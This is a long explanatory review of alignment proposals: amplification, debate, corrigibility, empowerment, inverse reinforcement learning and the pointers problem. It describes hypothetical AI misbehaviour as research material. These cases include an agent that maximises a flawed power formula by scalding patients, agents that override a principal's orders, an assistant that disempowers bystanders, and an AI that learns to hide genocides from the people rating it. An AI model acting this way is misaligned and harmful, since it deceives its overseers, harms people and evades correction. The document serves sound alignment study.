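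Suppose Hugh has to decide whether his mother should move into a nursing home. He asks one copy to compare the costs, another to read her medical notes and a third to list what she has said she would miss. If Hugh and every copy work for an hour each and pass questions to five others, the fourth level below Hugh contains 625 copies. The tree down to that level contains 781 people, including Hugh, and their work adds up to 781 hours, or about twenty working weeks, though nobody works for more than an hour.

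In the practical version, called iterated amplification, a machine's predictions replace the copies. The machine first learns to predict how Hugh answers simple questions. Hugh then answers harder questions with the machine's help, the machine learns to predict those answers, and the process repeats. The machine has to predict one person well, but it doesn't need its own account of what is good. Christiano says the result can't be more capable than the algorithm that makes the predictions, and he doesn't know whether it would be as capable. If Hugh is cautious about which advice he accepts, the system is more likely to reflect his interests, but it can do less.

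HCH leaves out everyone except Hugh, unless Hugh cares about them. It may also leave out anything that a person can learn only over years. A copy of Hugh can't become a cardiologist in an hour, and it isn't obvious that a thousand copies with an hour each could do a cardiologist's job. Critics compare the tree to a large organisation, where hundreds of capable people can still make a poor decision because nobody sees the whole problem. Defenders answer that real organisations have employees with conflicting aims and must pay them, while Hugh's copies share his aims and work for nothing. These differences don't show that every important question can be split into pieces that fit into an hour.

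Demski lists two other routes to amplified values. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers before human judges, and the amplified opinion is whatever would win an ideal debate. In recursive reward modelling, people write down what they value with the help of powerful agents they aligned earlier by the same method. Debate works best if, as Stuart Armstrong hypothesises, every terrible plan has a flaw that a person could put into words and that would make people reject the plan once they heard it. A debater could then find the flaw and point it out. One reader of Demski's post thought people might be able to recognise important features of a plan that no debate of reasonable length could establish.

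### Following instructions and accepting correction

A machine could aim to do what its overseer means by her instructions. A carer with this goal would explain the risk of salt to a patient who asked for it and then pass it, without trying to work out what a wiser patient would want. The machine would have to know enough about language and daily life to understand that "warm up the soup" includes turning off the gas afterwards, but it would not need to judge whether soup is good for people. Some alignment researchers expect this to be the default plan for agents based on language models.

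However, people can change their minds after giving an instruction. If a robot's only goal is to carry out an order to have the kitchen spotless by six, it has a reason to ignore its owner when she tells it to stop hoovering because the baby is asleep. She therefore needs to be able to withdraw an order, change the robot and switch it off. An agent that readily lets people do these things is corrigible. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

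In their version, the agent has the goal of giving a particular person or group, called the principal, the power to understand, guide, correct and control it. Obedience follows from this goal, even when an order has nothing to do with control, such as a request for pictures of cats. Spoken orders are one of the principal's means of correcting the agent, so ignoring even one would take power away from her. The agent also explains its flaws without being asped and checks with her before doing anything irreversible. If told to maximise a company's profits, it asks over what period, by what methods and whether it should report harm to others. If it finds the fridge door open, it closes the door and tells her, because she can easily reopen it later but can't make spoiled food fresh again.

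This goal is simpler than human values, because it does not mention friendship, beauty, adventure or anything else on Frankena's list. The agent must recognise the principal and know what counts as correcting an agent and what counts as manipulating a person. Harms thinks this is much less to learn. He also hopes that the goal would still work if the agent learned it slightly wrong. An agent with nearly all of human values may defend the incomplete set it has, because a change would make it worse at achieving what it wants now. An agent that is nearly corrigible will mostly let people change it, so they can fix what is still wrong.

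Harms argues against combining corrigibility with other goals, because any other goal would give the agent a reason to resist some corrections. For example, an agent that was corrigible but also wanted to protect the patient's heart would have a reason to stop the carer from changing its rules about salt.

The principal has to supply all the human values that a corrigible agent's goal leaves out. Potham and Harms teach corrigibility to a model through short stories, each with a verdict on whether the agent behaved correctly. In one, the principal orders the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. In another, she orders a pamphlet that calls the Holocaust a Hollywood invention, and the agent refuses and offers her accurate history. Both verdicts are negative because the agent pursues something other than the principal's power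 to correct it.

The choice of principal therefore matters a great deal. The principal can tell the agent to be helpful, harmless and honest with members of the public, and it would then refuse to write the pamphlet for a stranger. But nothing in the agent's goal would make it refuse the same request from the principal. Potham and Harms want certification for principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that block some harmful actions whoever orders them. Those limits would have to work from outside the agent, perhaps as a separate filter, because if they were part of its goal, corrigibility would no longer be its only goal. A committee could serve as principal, but Potham and Harms leave agents with several principals to later research.

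Harms has since found serious faults in his own proposal. In 2024 he had suggested a formula for the principal's power, and in 2025 he reported that an agent which maximised it would try to ruin the world. A small example shows why. Suppose a patient is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and a drink scores 1 for someone who wants it and 0 for someone who doesn't. The formula subtracts one average from another:

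- For the first average, the patient asks for a drink at random, whatever he really wants, and the score depends on whether he gets the drink he asked for.
- For the second, he asks for what he really wants, and the score depends on whether the result suits an unrelated wish, again tea or coffee at random.

An obedient machine scores 1 on the first average and 0.5 on the second, so the patient's power is 0.5. Subtracting the second average avoids crediting people for outcomes that would have suited them by luck.

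Suppose there is also an outcome that everyone hates, a scalded hand, which scores −10, and the machine knows the patient well enough to tell whether he is asking for what he really wants. If it obeys him when he isn't and scalds him when he is, the first average becomes (1 − 10) / 2 = −4.5 and the second becomes −10. The difference is 5.5, eleven times the obedient machine's score. Real patients usually do ask for what they want, so the higher-scoring machine would scald nearly all of them.

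Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, but none of the researchers who read it appears to have noticed the problem. Removing the second average fixes this example, since obedience then scores 1 and scalding scores −4.5. But when a request is unclear, the repaired formula can favour actions that would suit most of the principal's possible wishes, such as gathering resources until she clarifies the request. Harms has discarded the formula.

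Harms also came to think that he had made repairing a nearly corrigible agent sound too easy. A small fault in behaviour can have a deep cause, so correcting it might require a different kind of system, and building one could lose the corrigibility that the old system had. Testing may also miss the fault. A mechanic who works on a grinding engine until the noise stops may have fixed the engine or only silenced it, and he can find out by driving the car. Testing a very powerful AI in this way could itself cause a catastrophe. Harms now expects that, without a much better theory of how minds work, developers would stop finding faults long before they had a fully corrigible agent.

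Harms still considers the plan the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it. Jeremy Gillen, who used to work at MIRI, persuaded him of several of the plan's faults and is more pessimistic. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early attempt. Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Potham and Harms propose training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to see whether corrigibility holds up as models grow, but they report no results. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the idea with a benchmark or a training run.

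### Giving people more options

Corrigibility gives people power over the machine. A machine could instead try to increase people's power over their surroundings, as a carer does by putting the salt, pepper and lemon juice within someone's reach. Its goal would be to let a person's actions make as much difference as possible to what happens next.

Empowerment measures this difference. As *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) recounts, Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 as a motive for agents with no particular task. Salge and Polani later applied it to people. They suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules about empowerment, one of which requires a robot to keep human empowerment high.

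A person's empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between her actions A and the state S that follows:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here s is the present state, and the maximum is over all the ways she could distribute her choices among the available actions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first term is large when many different states can follow, and the second is small when each action has a predictable result.

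Suppose a woman in a hallway can reach two rooms. If she is equally likely to choose either, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up before he sees her choice, and none afterwards. Her empowerment is the largest this difference can be for any way of choosing, which is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If she chose one room nine times in ten, the difference would be only 0.47 bits. Now a robot unlocks a door that leads to two more rooms. With four equally likely rooms, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits before he sees her choice and still 0 afterwards, so her empowerment rises to 2 bits. The robot can work this out without knowing which room she wants.

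The second term excludes options she can't control. Suppose a lift stops at one of four floors at random, whichever button she presses. The first term is 2 bits because the four floors are equally likely. Seeing which button she pressed doesn't help the observer predict the floor, so the second term is also 2 bits and her empowerment is 0.

### Experiments with one person

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants. They illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The robot opens the wrong door if it guesses the person's goal wrongly, but opens B and C if it tries to increase her empowerment. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

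In their first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and a robot could move the blocks. One version of the robot watched the person's moves and inferred where she wanted to go. Another only increased her empowerment, which it estimated by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves and counting the distinct arrangements of person and blocks that resulted. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals for each setting. These are the results with the person in the centre and a block on every side:

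| Robot's method | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The robots that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment robot kept no list of goals and never got stuck this way, but it was slow. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two, so that a robot infers the goal when it can and switches to empowerment when the person is stuck. Inference did much better when the blocks trapped her in a corner, succeeding in at least 90 percent of trials even with a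 bad list of goals.

Computing empowerment exactly is too slow for real-time help, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the variance of the final states reached by sampled action sequences. They tested this with people playing Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft to a landing site with a few thrusters. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully at a significantly higher rate with its help. It did not outperform an assistant that knew where they wanted to land.

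In 2024 Myers and colleagues made the method practical in larger environments. Their assistant learned a representation of which future states tend to follow from which actions, and used it to increase the influence of the person's actions without inferring any rewards. They and most later researchers measure effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum over possible behaviours. For example, somebody who always goes to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of zero however many doors are open, because her actions never vary, so a robot using this measure would have no reason to unlock the other rooms for her.

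*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that complete a person's text. A predictable word gives its writer little influence over the rest of the document, so the assistant learns to write the predictable parts and leave the others to the person. A second language model estimates how predictable each word is. If it gives the next word a probability of 95 percent, the person would contribute about 0.07 bits by typing it. If the probability is 12.5 percent, the person would contribute 3 bits, so the assistant should stop and let them decide.

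However, predictability is a poor guide to what people want to do themselves. Anyone could predict that the patient will do up his buttons in the morning, so an assistant that followed this rule outside a text editor would do them up for him.

### When more options are not what people want

Empowerment ignores which options are worth having. A choice of four broom cupboards scores the same as a choice of a kitchen, a bedroom, a library and a garden. The logarithm also produces odd results. Freeing a prisoner to choose between two rooms adds 1 bit, the same as giving the owner of fifty rooms another fifty. Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2022 that skills learned by maximising mutual information are not optimal for every reward function, so even an agent meant to be ready for any goal can't rely on this measure alone.

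A more serious difficulty is that people give up options on purpose. A man who marries, retires or gives his house to his daughter usually has fewer options afterwards, and he may be right to do it, but the formula counts only the loss. On Du and colleagues' grid, empowerment was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners, so a powerful enough agent would have a reason to keep someone out of a corner even if she wanted to be there. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which the designers must decide. If it looks only to the end of breakfast, salt within reach gives the patient one more choice. If it looks ten years ahead, it might hide the salt, because a heart attack would take away nearly all his choices.

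Du and colleagues offer a partial reply, since they don't propose empowerment as an agent's entire goal. They add it to an ordinary reward function with a weight that the designers choose, and recommend it for cases where guessing the goal is too difficult or risky. That is reasonable for a robot that moves blocks, but with a more capable agent, somebody would have to decide when a person's wish should outweigh her future options, and the definition of empowerment doesn't help with that.

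### Helping one person at another's expense

All of these experiments had one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant was not trying to help. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms, which gives the manager more flexibility but makes it harder for her colleagues to meet. This harm is a side effect of a goal that covers only the manager.

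Yang and colleagues measure the harm by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant, for example one that acts at random. Suppose that with the random assistant, a bystander's four possible moves lead to four different places, and she makes each equally often. Her actions then carry 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If the trained assistant pushes boxes around so that two of the moves lead to one place and two to another, her actions carry only 1 bit, a loss of 1 bit. The full measure adds up these losses over an episode, giving later ones less weight.

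They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose influence overall. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more actions that help the user and hurt the bystander than the reference assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits from each. She then loses at least 3 bits from these actions. If everything else the assistant does can give her back at most 2 bits, she ends up with less influence than before.

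Yang and colleagues tested how often this happens by generating many small grid worlds with walls and boxes, in which a simulated user and bystander moved from goal to goal. The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27 and 96 percent of the worlds, depending on its capabilities and objective. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Changing the assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layout. The assistant could aim to empower both people jointly, but the user then received less reward. The bystander never adapted to the assistant, though a real person might, and small grids full of boxes probably produce more conflicts than an ordinary office. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often real assistants will disempower bystanders, but the results show that an assistant can do so without any hostile goal.

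*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective meant to include everyone from the start. It measures how well each person could achieve each of many possible goals and combines the results into one figure for that person's power. It then combines these figures across people, and finally combines the totals across all future times. This doesn't require knowing which goals people actually have, but it does require a model of the world and a model of how a person with a given goal would behave, so it still depends on knowledge of human psychology.

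The step that combines different people's power matters most for the bystander. If the robot added up everyone's power, it would be indifferent between giving two people 2 bits each and giving one of them 4 bits and the other none. A fair rule must prefer the equal division, but the designers have to choose how strongly. That choice is a moral judgment about how much one person may lose so that another can gain.

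| Goal | What the agent must already understand | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| CEV: do what humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals | Individual minds, and how learning and discussion would change them | Nobody has written the procedure, and different first versions may lead to different answers |
| HCH: do what one person would advise after consulting many copies of himself | How to predict that person's answers | Some problems may not divide into small pieces, and prediction errors can build up |
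| Following instructions: do what the overseer means | Language, common sense and who the overseer is | The agent may carry out an order after the overseer has changed her mind |
| Corrigibility: keep the principal able to understand, correct and control the agent | Who the principal is, and the difference between informing and manipulating her | A bad principal gets an obedient machine, and a wrong definition of her power can be disastrous |
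| Empowerment: let people's actions make as much difference as possible to what happens next | How the world responds to people's actions, and often how people behave | The agent may protect options that people want to use up, or help one person at another's expense |

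## Can what people want be worked out from what they do?

Every morning a carer offers her patient tea or coffee, and he takes the tea. After a week she concludes that he likes tea. A machine that aims at "what this patient would want" needs an explicit rule for inferring his wishes from his choices. Dewey's formula doesn't specify that rule, and assistance games also depend on one.

### A planner and a reward

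The usual rule treats a person as a reward function and a planner. His reward function, R, scores each thing he might do by how much he wants it. His planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes his habits and mistakes as well as his reasoning. His policy, π, is what he would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. An observer who knows the policy and assumes a particular planner can infer the reward function. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Economists infer preferences from purchases in much the same way. Once the reward function has been inferred, a machine can pursue the same rewards with a better planner.

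Most IRL methods assume that people are rational or nearly so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three standard planners, one perfectly rational and two with some randomness. In one of the random ones, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that the patient takes tea is

P(tea) = e^(βT) / (e^(βT) + e^(βC))

Here T and C are what tea and coffee are worth to him, and β is how reliably he picks the better option. If he takes tea nine times in ten, β × (T − C) equals ln 9, or about 2.2. An observer who assumes that β is 1 concludes that tea is worth 2.2 points more to him than coffee. The standard model allows only positive values of β. If β were −1, he would tend to pick the worse option, and the same choices would mean that coffee is worth 2.2 points more. The choices determine only the product β × (T − C),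 so the observer has to assume a value of β to work out T − C.

When the assumption is roughly right, the method works well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a study of Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption suits drivers because they usually know where they are going and rarely choose a road against their own preferences.

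### Three patients who take the tea

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer doesn't assume a particular planner. If a planner p ignores the reward function and always produces the policy π, then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

At least three kinds of patient would take the tea every morning:

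| Patient | What he wants | How he chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | Tea | Takes what he wants most | Tea |
| Perverse tea-hater | Coffee | Takes what he wants least | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | No preference | Takes tea regardless | Either |

Some ambiguities in IRL are harmless, such as whether every score in a reward function is doubled. Watching a rational person in enough different situations can resolve most others. The ambiguity about the three patients is neither harmless nor resolvable in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would add no information.

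Asking the tea-hater what he wants doesn't settle the question either, because his answer is also behaviour. If he chooses his words against his preferences, as he does his drinks, he will say that he loves tea.

### How badly could a helper do?

Regret is the difference between the best result a helper could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Suppose the drink the patient wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1. Bringing the wrong one has a regret of 2, the largest possible. If the helper brings tea with probability q, its expected regret is 2(1 − q) if he wants tea and 2q if he wants coffee. These add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. A helper that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no strategy can guarantee less.

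As with the drinks, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. This is because the helper's regrets under a reward function that allows the worst possible regret, and under the negative of that function, add up to at least that worst regret, so at least one of them is half of it or more. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the bound in 2017 for agents whose reward signal might be corrupted in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted signal of what humans want.

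The bound is on worst-case regret rather than average regret, and it assumes that the helper can't rule out any reward function. If one patient in a thousand hated tea but took it anyway, and the rest loved it, a helper that always brought tea would have an average regret of 0.002. But the helper couldn't learn that proportion by counting the patients who take tea, because both kinds take it, so it would have to get the figure from another source.

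### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the razor doesn't eliminate the theory that a man takes tea because he hates it, even though that theory looks needlessly complicated. Like Arbital, they measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that specifies them.

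Any pair that fits a person's behaviour also gives a program for that behaviour, which is to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. A few extra instructions will turn that shortest program into a pair, in at least three ways:

- The planner reproduces the behaviour and ignores the reward function, which is zero everywhere.
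- The reward function gives 1 for whatever the person would do anyway and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function penalises whatever the person would do, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Suppose the shortest program for everything a woman does is a million bits long and the extra instructions take a hundred. Each degenerate pair is at most about 1,000,100 bits long, and no pair that fits her behavior can be much shorter than a million. All three would be useless or worse as a guide to helping her. A machine that adopted the zero reward function would have no reason to do anything for her. It would copy her if it used the second pair, including her habit of losing her keys, and would avoid doing anything she would do if it used the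 third.

The true pair also has a close rival, in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. Engineers rely on this equivalence when they describe a controller as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward, but they know which convention they are using. A machine that mistook a person's costs for rewards would do that person as much harm as it could.

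Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann get similar results when they count long running times as complexity, though two of the three degenerate pairs then need an extra assumption about how planners read reward functions. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part.

They also conjecture that the true pair is not among the simplest. They point out that a full account of a person's planner would need a great deal of detail about biases. In one experiment, how much people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways,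 and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. If such judgments don't follow from behaviour, the true pair has to contain them as additional information.

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that this shows only that the true pair is complex. He argued that the behaviour is complex too, and that the shortest program for it might be the true planner working on the true reward function, since something like that presumably produced the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer. He added that the same argument would work against physics, where the theory that "the laws are empty, and the initial conditions list everything that ever happens" also fits all the data.

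Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and that the equivalent task here is predicting what people do, which doesn't require deciding what they want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how we attribute beliefs and desires to things in order to predict them, but in his post *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong wants to attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them. A description can be excellent for prediction without identifying which part of it describes the preferences to satisfy.

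The critic is right that the conjecture lacks a proof, but his objection is weaker against the reversed pair. That pair could be ten bits longer than the true one, and a rule that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit would make it about a thousand times less likely. But which pair is longer depends on the programming language, and a language designed around costs could make the wrong pair shorter. A ten-bit difference is a weak reason to trust a machine with a decision that could do so much harm.

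### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that nobody can deduce from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case never imply what ought to be the case without a further premise. The normative assumption that people usually drink what they like would be enough to rule out the perverse tea-hater.

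A few assumptions of this kind may not be enough. Armstrong estimated that two bits would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but pairs almost as bad would take their place. For example, a pair could describe a woman as acting out of habit on weekdays and loving whatever she does at weekends. He expects designers who kept excluding bad pairs to end up defining the right one by hand. If so, the pointer would no longer be short.

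Better assumptions might come from examining the process that produces a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she stays in. An observer can't tell from this move whether she wants his money and thinks she will probably win, or wants to flatter him and thinks she will probably lose. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and stayed in when it was above half, or estimated it from Bob's manner and stayed in when it was below half. The observer would still have to know that the variable called "chance of winning" really represented that. A human brain has no labels, so the observer would first have to match patterns of activity to concepts.

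Demski is encouraged by how often people correctly identify what others want and believe. He argues in *The Pointers Problem* that they must have prior knowledge that helps them do this, and that designers might be able to encode it in an AI. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people share such knowledge, since their theorem implies that human observers can't work out what someone wants from behaviour alone either. The carer relies on this knowledge, so never considers that a person who chooses tea might hate it and be acting against their own wishes.

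This is good evidence that a usable set of assumptions exists and that a human brain can hold it. It is weaker evidence that anyone can write the assumptions down. People recognise faces easily too, but nobody has managed to write out the rules they use. Agreement between people doesn't prove that they are right, because observers who share a false assumption will make the same mistakes. And people have practised judging what their neighbours want in ordinary situations, which may not prepare them to judge what someone would want from a technology that doesn't exist yet.

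De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people care about far more than their actions can show, but that a machine could infer some values from others. A man who wants to live to see his granddaughter's wedding and knows that his heart is weak probably wants to take his heart pills, even if nobody has seen him take one. To make such inferences, the machine must start with a few correct values.

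### Do people have a reward function at all?

Turner objects for a different reason. He doubts that people have utility functions (another name for reward or value functions). He thinks a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each of which makes some thoughts and actions more likely. On this view, an influence that reliably gets someone to buy ice cream is a liking for ice cream. Turner thinks it makes no sense to call it a hatred of ice cream combined with planning that always works against the person's goals, because people's goals and rationality are not entirely separate.

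Turner also expects ordinary learning to rule out perverse readings. A mind that learns to predict the world will form concepts of other people partly by reusing its concept of itself. So it would be unnatural for a mind that values happiness to think that everyone else values misery and pursues it so badly that they end up looking for happiness. Demski replied that by prior knowledge he had meant the tendencies that lead a learner to one reading over another, and Turner agreed that they no longer disagreed about this.

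Turner's account explains why people don't seriously consider the tea-hater, and it may well apply to an AI that learns mostly from human writing. But it depends on the learner's concept of itself being enough like a person, which designers would have to check. It also can't rule out every perverse reading of behavior, because some are correct. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An observer who assumed that they choose rationally would wrongly conclude that they want fewer treats.

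If Turner is right that people's decisions are shaped by many separate influences instead of one reward function, a machine must also decide which influences to serve. Sotala mentions the addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Both wishes affect what the addict does, and a machine could describe both accurately without knowing which one it should support.

### If the planner is roughly known

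Even if designers assume that people are more or less rational, and accept the risk of being wrong, behaviour doesn't reveal everything people want. Suppose a woman always presses the left button on a drinks machine and gets tea. She may want tea, or she may like the left button because it is easier to reach. Skalse and Abate prove that for the standard planners this kind of ambiguity does no harm as long as a helper that learns from her acts in the same environment. If the helper presses the left button for her, it is right either way. But if somebody refills the machine so that the left button gives coffee, the right button to press depends on which explanation is true, and the guarantee no longer holds.

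Watching her use the refilled machine would settle the question. More generally, observing people in several environments narrows down the possible rewards, but this only works for environments where somebody can watch them. Demski notes that the classic theorems for recovering a person's utility function from their choices require far more choices than anyone could make, many of them between options that make no sense.

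Errors in the assumed planner can do more damage. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) began to work out how far a person's behaviour may depart from the standard planners before the inferred rewards become wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, the inferred reward is sensitive to errors in the discount factor, which expresses how much less a person cares about later rewards.

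Suppose a man turns down a biscuit now and waits 50 minutes for a fresh scone. If he values each minute's rewards at 99 percent of the previous minute's, a scone in 50 minutes is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, as much to him as a scone now, so he must like scones at least 1.7 times as much as biscuits. If the true figure is 95 percent, the later scone is worth only 0.08 as much, and he must like scones at least 13 times as much as biscuits. A small error in estimating his patience can therefore cause a large error in estimating his tastes. Most IRL methods also assume that people discount at a constant rate, but psychologists find that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones.

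The inference is also sensitive to the assumed model of what each action leads to. If a patient turns left because he wrongly thinks the garden is there, and ends up in the laundry, an observer who assumes the patient knows the building will conclude that he wanted to go to the laundry. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the theory to this case by examining which models of the world are consistent with an agent's behaviour. There is usually a range of such models, so an observer can predict only a range of things the agent might do when its surroundings change.

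These theorems describe what can go wrong but not how often. In 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, inaccurate models of human planning caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better psychology should therefore make value learning more accurate, even if no model is ever exact.

People may also not yet know what they want. A new patient might try three kinds of tea on three days to find out which he likes, not because his preferences have changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover by trial and error what is rewarding. The observer can't recover the exact reward function, so the paper considers more modest aims, such as finding one that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

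### Biases that only an experiment can reveal

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer could at least tell that someone is biased. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses between options, each choice turns out well or badly, and the observer sees only the choices. Suppose the tea is good on 80 percent of days and the coffee on 40 percent, but the patient is an optimist who mistakes half of the bad cups for good ones. To him, the tea seems good 90 percent of the time and the coffee 70 percent. An unbiased patient in a care home where the drinks really were good that often would make each choice with the same probability as he does. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can tell such people apart better than guessing, however many choices the observer sees.

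Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. A man convinced that the tea is good blames a bad cup on his toothpaste, and the more convinced he is, the more bad cups he explains away. He may stay with a worse drink forever. An observer who controls the drinks can test for this bias by spoiling the tea several times in a row. An unbiased man stops ordering it, while a biased one continues. Biechy and colleagues show that enough bad cups can make the probability of a wrong diagnosis arbitrarily small, provided that the man was confident enough about the tea beforehand. The main version of the proof requires him to keep drinking it throughout the test.

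The test doesn't work for every bias. A pessimist who mistakes some good cups for bad ones, but never bad ones for good, reacts to a spoiled cup exactly as an unbiased person would. The test also couldn't identify a perverse tea-hater, because Biechy and colleagues assume in their model that everyone prefers the drink that seems better to them.

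## What if the AI does not share the concepts people care about?

Suppose a machine has learned that a patient wants to be rid of his depression. It still has to find depression in its own model of the world, which may not contain that concept. The patient's doctor can see that he sleeps badly, eats little and has stopped phoning his friends, but she can't see the depression itself. Depression is a latent variable, meaning something people infer to explain what they observe. Friendship is also a latent variable, which people infer from visits, jokes and loans of money.

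Latent variables can greatly reduce how many numbers a prediction requires. Suppose the doctor wants to predict five symptoms, each of which a patient either has or lacks. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a full table of their probabilities takes 31 numbers (the last one follows, because they add up to 1). If a single hidden condition explains why the symptoms go together, she needs only 11 numbers: how common the condition is, and how likely each symptom is with it and without it. For ten symptoms, she needs 21 numbers instead of 1,023. Demski suggests in *The Pointers Problem* that, for reasons like these, evolution probably favoured brains that posit latent variables.

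None of this shows that the hidden condition exists. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning that the term "latent variable" misleads people into imagining a real thing that they only need to measure. On his view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for how scores on certain tests rise and fall together. But people don't treat depression or friendship as shorthand. They may have formed these concepts because they were useful for prediction, but they come to care about the things themselves.

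### Why good news is not enough

The central claim of Wentworth's 2020 post *The Pointers Problem* is that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. Our eyes receive light, but we care about the trees, cars and other people whose existence we infer from it. We don't care directly about molecules either, and people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

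People also want these things to be as they wish, not just to look that way. A father wants his daughter in Canada to be happy. If his carer forged cheerful letters from her, he would think she was happier, but he wouldn't have what he wanted. People even care about things they will never find out, such as whether a friend who vanished ten years ago has had a good life.

A person chooses the action a with the highest E[U(Z) | a], where Z is the latent variables, U scores them, and E averages over what the person believes about them. A helpful machine should raise U(Z), but people's choices and answers depend only on their estimate of it. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. Some contain a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. People rank a world lower if they happen to notice mass graves in the pictures, so the AI learns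 to keep genocides out of the news.

Having people rank the AI's actions instead doesn't help much. They can't predict everything an action would lead to, and they may have no concept for the action at all, as a medieval farmer had none for genetic engineering.

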